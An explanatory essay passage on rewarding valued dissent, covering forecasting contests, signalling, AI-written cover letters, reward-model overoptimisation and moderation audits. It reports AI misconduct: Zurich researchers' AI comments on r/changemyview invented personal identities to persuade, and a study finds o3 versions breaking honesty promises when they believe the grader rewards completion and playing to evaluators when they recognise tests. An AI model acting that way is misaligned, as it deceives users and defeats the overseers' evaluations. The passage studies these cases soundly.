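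The result depends on forecasters not knowing how good they are. Better-informed people have reason to make forecasts further from the mean, so someone confident of their ability may exaggerate to show it. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite findings that older forecasters stray further from the consensus, which would make sense if people learn about their ability over a career. In a workplace, the same pattern might lead a new employee to play down a serious objection and a senior colleague to overstate it.

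### Worse forecasters and a better crowd

Exaggeration makes individual forecasts less accurate. If forecasters put a weight of *F* on their signals, the expected squared error of one forecast is

*F*² / τ + (1 − *F*)² / ν

The first term comes from the error in the signal, and the second from the pull of the shared mean. In the average of a very large crowd, the signal errors cancel out and only the second term remains. With ν = τ = 1, the results are:

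| Forecasters' aim | Forecast when the signal is 10 | Squared error of one forecaster | Squared error of a very large crowd's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty | 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Winning a prize | 6.18 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Reputation with a naive audience | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The contest makes each forecaster slightly less accurate but reduces the crowd's error by about 40%, because exaggeration partly corrects for the shared-information problem, in which a plain average counts common knowledge too many times. Even the average of two forecasts picked at random from this contest has an expected error of 0.34, compared with 0.38 for two honest ones.

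*The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (2013) reaches the same conclusion for contests in which each forecaster has one common signal and one private one. When private signals are highly correlated, contestants partly randomise their forecasts, but their average still beats the average of honest forecasts. *The Promise of Prediction Contests* (Pfeifer, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl, 2014) describes how exaggerating increases an individual forecaster's expected squared error but also the chance of winning.

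Only someone who averages all the forecasts benefits. A manager who asks just one contestant gets something less accurate than an honest forecast. The result could be worse still if the manager hears only from the boldest contestants, because their errors won't cancel.

Even someone who sees every forecast may not need the exaggeration. Witkowski and colleagues point out that the result concerns a simple average, and that better ways of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averages and can use honest reports. In the example, the average of a very large honest crowd is exactly half the true number, so anyone who knows the precisions can double it to get the right answer. They could also get it by dividing the average of the contest forecasts by 0.618. The contest improves the result only for someone who takes a simple average or doesn't know enough about the forecasters to do better.

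### When contestants have nothing to add

The crowd also needs private information. Suppose nobody has run a pilot, so that τ = 0. Honest forecasters would all say 0, with an expected squared error of 1, and would have to share the prize. Anyone who moved slightly to one side would win almost half the time. In the symmetric equilibrium with unlimited contestants, they choose their forecasts at random from the same distribution as the true number. Each forecast's expected squared error doubles to 2, while that of the crowd's average stays at 1 because the forecasts contain no information about the true number beyond what everyone already knew.

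All of this disagreement comes from the prize. An outsider might still mistake it for a healthy range of opinion, because it includes bold optimists, bold pessimists and a cautious middle, and some of them will turn out to be nearly right.

Very weak information gives an intermediate result. If each signal is a hundredth as precise as the shared knowledge, contestants give it almost ten times the weight they would in an honest forecast. The expected error of a single forecast rises from 0.99 to 1.72, while that of the crowd's average falls from 0.98 to 0.82. The company gets a somewhat better average, but each individual forecast is much less useful.

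Some evidence suggests that professional forecasters exaggerate too. Ottaviani and Sørensen report that Eric Zitzewitz found strong exaggeration among stock analysts, although earlier tests by Michael Keane and David Runkle found no clear bias. The contest model could explain Zitzewitz's result, but so could analysts knowing their own ability and wanting to show it off. *Biased surveys*, a presentation on strategic forecasting, estimates that forecasters' honest beliefs are 30–100% less spread out than the forecasts they submit, where 100% would mean they all believe the same thing. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on a model of forecasters' incentives, but it is good reason not to treat a wide spread of published opinions as proof of independent thinking.

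### Extreme probabilities

Competition can also distort forecasts of an event's probability. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one they believe.

In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes that an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a rival says 90%. If the first forecaster honestly says 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they say 95% instead, they win if it happens, which they think has an 80% chance. The exaggeration lowers their expected score by only 2.25 points on the 100-point scale.

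Honesty can even make it impossible for the best forecaster to win. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true 50% chance. One contestant correctly says 50%, another says 90% and a third says 10%. The second wins if the event happens and the third wins if it doesn't, so the first never wins. Denrell and Fang found that a spectacular success can go to somebody with poor judgment, and this is another way it can happen. Adding events doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a large tournament gives many people a chance to be lucky. Using simulations, Aldous (2021) finds in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* that the winner may well not be one of the most accurate forecasters.

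Some contestants choose their entries strategically. The data-science company Kaggle runs an annual contest to predict US college basketball games. The 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, described in an interview building one model of the games and another of what the other contestants would submit, then searching for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that a well-calibrated person who exaggerates to win will look overconfident. A decision maker who knows how much each contestant exaggerates can correct for it and remain well calibrated. But one who takes a contestant's 95% at face value could cancel a launch they would have allowed if the contestant had honestly reported 80%.

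### When the best forecaster plays it safe

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a forecaster who is far ahead may do better by moving their forecasts towards the others', however many events there are. People often assume that exaggeration disappears over many events, because skill then matters more than luck. Even if it does, forecasters won't always report honestly.

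In their model, one forecaster, the expert, knows the probability of every event, and the others know nothing and give each one a 50% chance. Suppose there are 32 events, each with a 90% chance of going the way the expert expects. On the quadratic score, an expert who honestly says 90% loses to the others if ten or more events go the wrong way. An expert who says 70% loses only if 13 or more do, which cuts the chance of losing from about one in 1,200 to about one in 180,000.

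The expert accepts a lower expected score in exchange for a score that varies less, much as a basketball team with a big lead runs down the clock. Against rivals who say exactly 50% every time, 51% would be even safer, but 70% works even if the rivals stray a little from 50%.

The gain in this example is too small to matter to most people. It matters more with only 12 events, where hedging cuts the chance of losing from 2.6% to 0.4%. The distortion is large in both cases, because the only informed person hides half the difference between their opinion and the group's. When a group believes 50%, a warning of 90% is the kind of dissent it needs to hear in full.

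The direction of the distortion also depends on the number of events. With a single event and one uninformed rival, in equilibrium the expert claims certainty and the rival chooses between 0% and 100% at random. An outsider therefore can't correct the forecasts by assuming that everyone exaggerates.

Monroe and colleagues also show that two contestants will be roughly honest if each thinks they have a real chance of winning and is unsure enough about the outcomes and the other's forecasts. Those conditions may hold in some close contests, but they're less likely to hold when one technician knows about a faulty relay and the team doesn't.

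### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without some randomness in how it chooses the winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Their solution is a lottery for each event, in which better forecasts improve a contestant's odds. If there are *n* forecasters and scores run from 0 to 1, a forecaster's chance of winning the lottery is

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others)

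Forecasters can't affect each other's scores, so they can improve their chance of winning only by improving their own expected score. Under a proper scoring rule, they do that by reporting what they believe. The forecaster who believes 80% while a rival says 90% now expects a 50.5% chance of winning by saying 80% and 49.4% by saying 95%.

The drawback, as those numbers also show, is that honesty is best by only a small margin and the winner is close to random. With 100 forecasters, the best one can never have more than a 2% chance of winning a lottery, even if their forecasts are perfect and everyone else's are completely wrong.

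To choose better winners, the organisers can hold a lottery for each of many events and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Frongillo and colleagues show that the number of events needed grows roughly in proportion to *n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of forecasters, compared with log *n* for an ordinary contest in which everyone is honest. With 100 forecasters, their proofs guarantee a 95% chance of choosing someone whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best after about 1,500 events in the ordinary contest and 440,000 with lotteries. No company has hundreds of thousands of launches to forecast, though a real contest might need far fewer events because these are worst-case guarantees.

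For this version to guarantee honesty, forecasters must also treat the events as independent. Overheating, complaints and fires after the same launch clearly aren't. The organisers can instead average each person's chances over all the events and hold a single lottery, which keeps honesty the best strategy even for related events. But then the best of 100 forecasters has at most a 2% chance of winning the prize, no matter how many questions there are.

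Frongillo and colleagues propose another random method that needs only about as many events as an ordinary contest, but it makes forecasts nearly honest rather than completely honest. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say in *WOMAC* that they know of no meaningful competition that has used either method, and they attribute this partly to organisers' dislike of choosing winners at random.

Srinivasan and colleagues' own method, which has no lottery, compares each forecast with the average forecast of the most accurate other contestants, usually about the top 5%, instead of with the outcome. If an event with a 5% chance happens, this is much fairer to someone who sensibly said 6%. On data from a 2023 contest with 50 questions and 1,683 forecasters, its scores predicted accuracy on other questions better than ordinary scores did. Srinivasan's team also gives theoretical reasons to expect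 better incentives, but doesn't prove that contestants will be honest.

This method would heavily penalize a lone dissenter. Suppose the technician gives the relay a 90% chance of failing, the best of the other forecasters average 5%, and the relay fails. The ordinary quadratic score gives the technician 99 points out of 100. This method compares forecasts with the 5% average instead, so it scores the technician 28 and gives full marks to anyone who said 5%. It reduces the effect of luck by assuming that the best forecasters are collectively close to the truth, which a dissenter denies.

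### Paying people to be a correct minority

A group could also reward dissent openly, but only when it's right. Mann and Helbing (2016), in *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, simulate a large group predicting a yes-or-no outcome that depends on many factors. Each member can watch only one and votes based on what they see. Members gradually copy whoever earns more.

If everyone who is right gets the same reward, almost everyone watches the most important factor. If those who are right split a fixed prize, people spread out somewhat, but with 10,000 factors the majority is right only about 65% of the time. When Mann and Helbing instead reward people only if they are right and fewer than half of the others are, the majority is right almost 100% of the time, because members move to factors that the group has neglected.

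The result is impressive, but members of the model choose only what to look at and always vote for what they see. In a real company, people can also choose what to say, and then the rule fails badly. Anyone who can guess the majority's view earns nothing by agreeing with it, because the rule rewards only people who are right when the majority is wrong. An engineer who is 99% sure that the majority is right would still do best to vote against it.

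*Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* (2022) also supports competitive rewards for independent judgment. But according to the paper, more individuals will be wrong even if the group's vote is right more often, organisers would have to tune the rewards to the group's size and its members' certainty, and only experiments can show whether such schemes work.

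### From forecasts to arguments

Mann and Helbing exclude questions that have no discoverable answer, which rules out many of the arguments people have on forums and at work. In a forecasting contest, the chance of being right limits how far people exaggerate. The contest model suggests that if a prize were offered for the best objection on a question with no discoverable answer, people would still have a reason to differ from everyone else, but the only limit on exaggeration would be what the judges accept.

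Suppose ten engineers have all seen thermostats overheat, and the company offers $1,000 for the best objection to the launch, split among everyone who makes it. The engineers think there's an 80% chance that the judges will choose overheating and a 10% chance that they will choose ugly packaging. If all ten write about overheating, each can expect $80. One who switches to packaging can expect $100, despite not caring about packaging. The company then hears about a serious fault from nine people instead of ten, and has to read an objection that nobody believes in.

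One such objection does little damage, but more engineers will switch if the judges prefer novelty or have trouble telling good objections from bad ones. In the extreme case, the engineers resemble the forecasters with no private information, who spread their forecasts at random to avoid matching each other.

The benefit to the crowd mostly doesn't carry over from forecasts to objections. Forecasts that are too high and too low can cancel out in an average, but two exaggerated objections to a launch don't, even if one calls it reckless and the other timid. Somebody has to read both and work out what the writers really think. When the precisions are known, there is a formula for how much a forecast exaggerates, but there is none for an objection.

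Readers may respond by discounting every forecast, which hurts honest people. In the numerical example, a reader who knows that everyone is competing should treat a forecast of 6.18 as evidence for 5, which means multiplying it by about 0.81. If one engineer ignores the prize and honestly says 5, the reader will interpret that as about 4.

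## Imitating good faith

No formula can remove the exaggeration from an objection, so readers often look for signs that the writer is sincere. Someone who hedges, thanks their opponents, cites sources and admits doubts seems to be arguing in good faith. Good-faith mimicry means displaying these signs without being sincere.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when such signs can be informative, using the example of employers who can see an applicant's education but not their ability. Education can distinguish able applicants from others only if it is easier for able applicants to get. Otherwise everyone has the same reason to get it.

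Suppose the thermostat team promises a careful reply to any message with at least six accurate references to the test log. Anyone who wants a reply will spend up to 20 minutes to get one. A sincere objector has already read the log and needs 2 minutes per reference. Someone who only wants to waste the team's time needs 5 minutes per reference because they have to read the log first.

| | Sincere | Insincere |
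| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of a reply | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Cost of six references by hand | 12 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Gain from writing by hand | +8 | −10 |
| Cost with a language model | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Gain with a language model | +19 | +19 |

More generally, if a reply is worth *V* and each reference costs a sincere person *a* and an insincere person *b*, a requirement of *n* references separates the two when

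*V* / *b* < *n* < *V* / *a*

When writers find references by hand, requiring anywhere from five to nine separates sincere writers from insincere ones. With a language model that finds each reference in 10 seconds, the limit is 120 for both groups, so no requirement separates them. If 80 of every 100 people who write to the team are sincere, six references used to prove that a writer was sincere. Now the chance that a writer with six references is sincere is still 80%, the same as before the team read the message.

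Honest people don't have to lose anything by sending the signal. An engineer who wants everyone to read the test log, for example, may be glad of a reason to cite it. In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) use a mathematical model of animal communication to show that an honest signal can leave its sender no worse off, or even better off. Its honesty depends on how much a faker would lose by copying it.

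Thanks and hedges were always weak signals of good faith, because almost anyone can add them. Admitting a doubt used to be more informative, since it weakens the case of someone who only wants to win. But if a forum awards points for admitting doubts, the points make up for the weaker case, and the signal stops working even if everyone writes their own posts.

### What happened to cover letters

The best evidence that a signal weakens when text becomes easy to produce comes from Freelancer.com, where people apply for short jobs with a bid and a written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely each proposal was tailored to the job. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Tailoring took effort then, and it predicted who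 would complete the job, but it no longer did once the models were widely used.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often.

The site introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks then fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell them apart. Honest objectors who still check every reference themselves may likewise get less credit for it. But the paper found no change in overall hiring or job completion, so the damage may be smaller in practice than in the simulation.

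Experienced employers adjusted more than inexperienced ones, and other readers may hardly adjust. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though AI writing is common.

In Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can sometimes make differences in skill clearer, even though it makes text easier to produce. This could happen if skilled people get more out of the tool. But it's hard to see why sincere people would be better than insincere people at getting a language model to sound sincere.

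### The experiment on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, the Reddit forum that awards deltas for changed minds. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the comments:

- *Generic* comments came from language models that saw only the original post.
- *Personalised* comments also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments.
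- *Community-aligned* comments came from a model trained on comments that had previously earned a delta.

For each post, the software wrote 16 candidate replies, and an LLM judge picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, of which the researchers analysed 478 after discarding those that had since disappeared.

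| Comments | Share that earned a delta |
| --- | --- |
| Personalised | 18% |
| Generic | 17% |
| Community-aligned | 9% |
| Human baseline | 3% |

According to the draft, no user ever suggested that the comments came from an AI.

Copying the style of successful comments worked about half as well as the generic approach. The comparison is unclear because the community-aligned comments came from one model and the others from a mixture of three, but it might suggest that the community's manner matters less than the argument. The human baseline is also low because it includes every direct reply to a post, however hasty, while each AI comment had beaten 15 others.

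The AI also invented personal histories. *META*, the CMV Mod Team's (2025) announcement to the forum, lists comments in which the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers couldn't check these claims and had good reason to treat them as testimony. The draft doesn't report how often such comments earned deltas, so it can't show how much of the persuasion depended on false evidence.

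The moderators objected that nobody had consented, that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments their ethics committee approved to personalised ones without seeking approval for the change. They also noted that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, calling the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unworkable and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

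The ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible, according to Swissinfo. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but initially defended publication. A spokesperson later said the researchers had decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, and the results remain a draft.

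Hidden persuasion seems much weaker when people haven't asked for an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this chatbot had moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. People on r/changemyview had asked for counterarguments, which probably helped the AI more than its disguise did.

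### Training against a score

The Zurich software selected comments using an LLM judge. A developer can go further and train a language model to get high scores from a judge. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer hedged and courteous answers, the language model will learn to hedge and be courteous, whether or not it gets better at responding to reasons.

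*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, measured how far this can go before the answers get worse. Because human labels were too expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised answers against the smaller models. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the gold model's scores rose at first and then fell.

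The simplest method generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Using natural logarithms, the distance from ordinary answers is

*d* = √[log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*]

and the gold score, counted from its starting value, follows the curve

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The first term is the benefit of selection and the second is the damage from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example:

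| Answers generated | *d* | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

In this example, picking the best of 16 drafts gets most of the available benefit. A forum that uses a score only to choose between a few drafts may therefore be fairly safe. Training is riskier because it can move a model much further from where it started. Training follows a slightly different curve, *d*(α − β log *d*), which also rises and then falls.

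Larger reward models and more data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. These were GPT-3-era models, so a current judge might need fewer labels. The gold judge was also a model with its own faults, so its score could rise while people found the answers worse.

Later work found the same problem with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Performance still fell after too much optimisation, even after correcting for the models' habit of writing longer answers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a much larger gold model and derived a new curve that fits their results closely. They also say performance can plateau or get worse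 as optimisation continues.

A model can also learn to work out what its grader rewards. This is hard to detect, because a model trying to please the grader and one trying to do what its developers intend will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of made-up documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while the other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

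The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training:

| Version | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later version looks much more honest than the earlier one if it believes the grader rewards honesty, and much less honest if it doesn't. Højmark and colleagues found the same upward trend on several coding tasks, though its strength varied. They also cite 2025 research in which models trained on overt reward hacking behaved worse on unrelated prompts.

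These results are a serious warning for anyone training a model to argue in good faith, though they don't show how the public version of o3 behaves. A model may score high for admitting mistakes only because it has learned that the judge rewards admissions.

### Devil's advocates

Some groups imitate dissent openly by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the plan whatever their own opinion. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes an experiment on this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant thought a compensation award should be low and saw that two others agreed. A fourth person either agreed or argued for a high award. Some participants believed that this person really wanted a high award, while others knew that the experimenter had asked the person to argue for one. The arguments were identical because the experimenters had written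 them in advance.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them and coded each as original or paraphrased. The devil's advocate seemed to make people think of more support for their initial view, while the sincere dissenter led to more varied thinking.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position and one known to agree with it. Judged by the number and quality of the solutions people produced, the sincere dissenter was more effective than all three.

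In the last comparison, the devil's advocate believed what they were arguing. *Conviction by Proxy*, a Before the Meeting blog post on running meetings, assumes that people respond defensively to a devil's advocate because the objection seems insincere. If so, a facilitator could pass on real doubts anonymously without causing the same reaction. But insincerity can't be the whole explanation if an advocate who was known to hold the opinion they argued also did worse. Being assigned to disagree may itself make an objection easier to dismiss.

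Devil's advocates can still be better than other formal methods. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared them with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates a plan against a rival plan based on different assumptions. Across 25 groups, those with devil's advocates produced better assumptions but took longer to plan.

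Language models can easily play devil's advocate. In a 2024 experiment, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues added an AI devil's advocate to groups that were making decisions with advice from another AI system. Advocates that challenged the system's advice showed some promise in helping groups judge when to rely on it. The experiment doesn't show that an AI can replace a colleague who really disagrees.

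### Whether sincerity matters

If the test log shows that nine units overheated, the thermostats are dangerous whether an engineer, a troll or a language model points it out. Rejecting a sound argument because of its source is a mistake. Nemeth's participants arguably made a version of this mistake, since they responded differently to the same words. Kalla's result also shows that an argument from a chatbot with no stake in the policy can change minds.

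But sincerity can be evidence when readers can't see everything the writer has seen. Suppose the team has tested ten batches of thermostats. Each batch has a 10% chance of failing if the design is sound and a 50% chance if it is faulty. The team thinks there is a 20% chance that the design is faulty. Then somebody truthfully reports that batch seven failed.

If a sincere engineer picked one batch at random and would have reported either result, the failure is five times as likely with a faulty design as with a sound one, so the report raises the chance of a faulty design from 20% to 56%. If the writer wanted to stop the launch and searched all ten batches for a failure, they had a 65% chance of finding one even with a sound design, and an almost 100% chance with a faulty one. The same true report then raises the chance of a faulty design only to 28%.

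The writer's motive no longer matters once the team sees the results for all ten batches. Sincerity therefore matters most for claims that readers can't check, such as the AI's invented experiences on r/changemyview. It also matters when deciding how long to keep talking, because a sincere critic is more likely to stop when somebody answers the question.

### Signals that are harder to fake

Objectors can stake something on a claim. Suppose the team asks for a $50 deposit with each factual objection, and returns it with a $10 bonus if the test log supports the claim. An engineer who is 90% sure of having read the log correctly would gain $4 on average. Someone who makes up a claim with a 5% chance of being right would lose $47 on average. Számadó and colleagues describe this kind of signal, which benefits honest people and is expensive to fake.

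Dissenters should lose their stake if the fact they stated is wrong, not if the disaster they warned about doesn't happen. Requiring a deposit to predict a fire would silence an engineer who correctly sees a 20% risk, just as deducting a point for each miss would. Even a well-designed deposit is harder on an intern than on a rival company that wants to delay the launch.

Reputation is a stake that requires no money, and employers on Freelancer.com relied on it more when cover letters became less informative. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%. They warn that this may favour established workers over newcomers. Reputation may also be a poor substitute for cover letters, because Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics such as reputation explain only about 3% of the variation in the ability that workers'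 proposals used to signal.

Online reputations are also easy to fake. The Zurich accounts earned more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, while pretending to be people. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that old accounts are for sale and that upvotes cost about two cents each. In an audit described in Search Engine Journal's *Reddit AI Search Picks Already-Popular Comments, Audit Finds*, a comment's vote ranking had the strongest association with whether Reddit's AI search used it. Formal comments and those with links were also more likely to be used, while those that drew on personal experience were less likely. The audit was observational, but a newcomer with first-hand knowledge and no votes seems to be at a disadvantage.

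Another test is to ask objectors to answer the strongest reply to their argument. A person who has thought about the problem can do this more easily than one who has memorised a complaint. But a language model can now write a plausible answer for either of them, so a general answer proves little. It's better to ask about something that only a person with direct experience would know, such as which units the technician heard clicking twice, and then check the answer.

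Some indirect evidence suggests that effort on a particular case remains informative. On Freelancer.com, workers who spent one standard deviation longer editing an AI draft were 0.29 percentage points more likely to get a job offer, which is about two thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. Cui and colleagues compared each worker's applications with that worker's others, so the result isn't just due to some workers being better than others. But workers may have spent more time on jobs that suited them. Demanding detailed answers would also burden newcomers who don't know the team's jargon or are writing in a second language.

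Consistency across settings is probably the hardest of these signals to fake. Someone who demands a larger sample before accepting bad news about the thermostats should also demand one before accepting good news. The experiment with o3 is good evidence for this approach, since behaviour that looked honest under one belief about the grader disappeared under another. But the test has to conceal its purpose, because Højmark and colleagues found that models openly told the grader's preferences sometimes recognised the test and chose what they thought the evaluators wanted.

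Applying hidden tests to people would raise the same objections as the Zurich experiment. Tracking what they write elsewhere would be intrusive and could mislead. A junior engineer may be blunt with colleagues but cautious with the manager, because the manager decides who gets promoted. A new employee has no earlier objections to compare with current ones.

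## Using the measures without rewarding them directly

A measure that people can fake may still be useful if not much depends on it. The forum's owners could use an imperfect score for valued dissent in four ways:

| Use | What the score does | Pressure on the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | The owners train the moderation program to maximise it | Strong and constant |
| Constraint | The program reduces conflict but can't delete comments that score above a limit | Strong near the limit, little elsewhere |
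| Trigger for review | A person reads high-scoring comments before the program deletes them | Moderate, because a high score earns only a reading |
| Audit | People use it to check a sample of past decisions | Weak, unless somebody's reward depends on the result |

Training a program to maximise the score is the riskiest use, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including behaviour that the score wrongly rates highly, and every form of Goodhart's law can apply.

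If the score is used as a constraint instead of a reward, the program can still benefit from deleting valuable dissent that scores low. Suppose the program is rewarded for reducing heated replies but can't delete comments that score above 0.8 for argument quality. It can't delete the polite objection if that scores 0.85. But the technician's "The relay sounds wrong" might score 0.2, and if it draws heated replies, the program gains by deleting it. Writers, including trolls, also have a reason to polish their comments until they score above 0.8.

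If a high score only triggers a review by a moderator, a troll who fakes one wastes the moderator's time but doesn't get to stay. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 comments that the program is about to delete are valued dissent, and the score flags 70% of these and 10% of the rest. The moderators will read 118 comments and save 21 valued ones, more than one in six, compared with about one in 33 if they read at random. The other nine valued comments are still deleted, so the moderators should also read some unflagged comments to learn what the score misses.

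An audit puts the least pressure on the score because it comes after the decisions and doesn't reward any writer. But it can still become an objective. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of its program, audits 400 removals from each and keeps the version with the least valued dissent among them. If 3% of the removals are valued dissent in every version, the lowest of the 20 counts will typically be about six, or 1.5%, by chance. The company would need to audit a new sample to discover that nothing had improved.

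### Auditing what the program removed

Suppose the program removed 50,000 comments last year. Reviewers read 400 of them, chosen at random, and judge that 12 were valued dissent, which is 3%. Another sample would have given a slightly different answer. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a share *p* in a sample of *n*, its two ends are

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

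where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here the interval runs from 1.7% to 5.2%, so the program probably removed between about 860 and 2,600 pieces of valued dissent, with 1,500 as the best single estimate. Reading 1,600 comments instead of 400 would roughly halve the width of the interval.

The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the reviewers' mistakes, which could matter more. Suppose they recognise 70% of valued dissent and mislabel 2% of other comments as valued dissent. The true share *x* then satisfies 0.7*x* + 0.02(1 − *x*) = 0.03, so it is about 1.5%. If they still recognise 70% but never mislabel other comments, it is about 4.3%.

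An average can also hide a serious problem in one part of the forum. If 40 of the 400 removed comments came from threads about safety, and those 40 included eight of the 12 comments that were valued dissent, then valued dissent makes up 20% of the program's removals in those threads and about 1% elsewhere.

Scoring only the comments that remain, which are the ones readers see, could completely miss the loss of good objections. Suppose the forum started with 1 million comments, of which 49,000 (4.9%) were valued dissent. The program removed 50,000 comments, including 1,500 good objections. That leaves 950,000 comments, of which 47,500 (5.0%) are valued dissent. The discussion looks slightly better than before because the program also removed a lot of rubbish.

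An audit of removals also misses objections that people never posted, so the owners could use an anonymous survey to ask members what they have held back. They should count a comment as removed if the program ranked it so low that nobody saw it.

### Combining, hiding and changing the measures

Using several measures together makes faking harder, as long as the same trick doesn't raise all of them. Suppose three measures each detect 80% of valued dissent and their errors are independent. Protecting only comments that pass all three would protect 51% of valued dissent. Requiring comments to pass only one would protect 99%, but a troll would then need to fake only the weakest measure.

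In practice the measures' mistakes won't be independent. A short warning from someone who can't explain it may score badly on several measures at once, while a language model can add courtesy, figures and an unusual angle to the same comment. Looking for comments on which the measures disagree may be more useful. The rude warning about overheating scores badly for tone and well for evidence, so a person should read it.

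The owners could also keep the measures secret so that people don't know what to imitate. This protection tends to weaken over time, because anyone can post different versions of a comment and see which ones survive. Changing the measures frequently makes that harder, but then the owners can't tell whether this year's audit results are better than last year's unless they score a fixed set of old comments with each new version.

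Secrecy is also unfair to the people whose comments disappear. Unless they are told why, they can't correct their mistake or show that the program made one. An honest engineer probably loses more from this than a troll, who can open another account. The owners can avoid most of this problem by publishing the rules, giving each author a specific reason and keeping secret only which decisions they will check. Tax authorities similarly apply public rules without announcing whose returns they will examine.

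Fresh panels are harder to game than a fixed measure. For each batch of comments, the forum could draw five members at random and show them removed comments mixed with ones that stayed up, without saying which were removed. Luck would affect each verdict, as it does in event lotteries for forecasters, but writers couldn't study the panelists' tastes or pressure them in advance.

A random panel will mostly reflect the majority, though. If a fifth of a large forum shares a dissenter's view, only 6% of five-person panels will have a majority who share it, but 67% will have at least one member who does. Letting any one member send a comment for a second look therefore protects minorities much better than a majority vote does. It doesn't ensure expertise, since five random members may know nothing about relays.

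### Rewarding agreement between people who usually disagree

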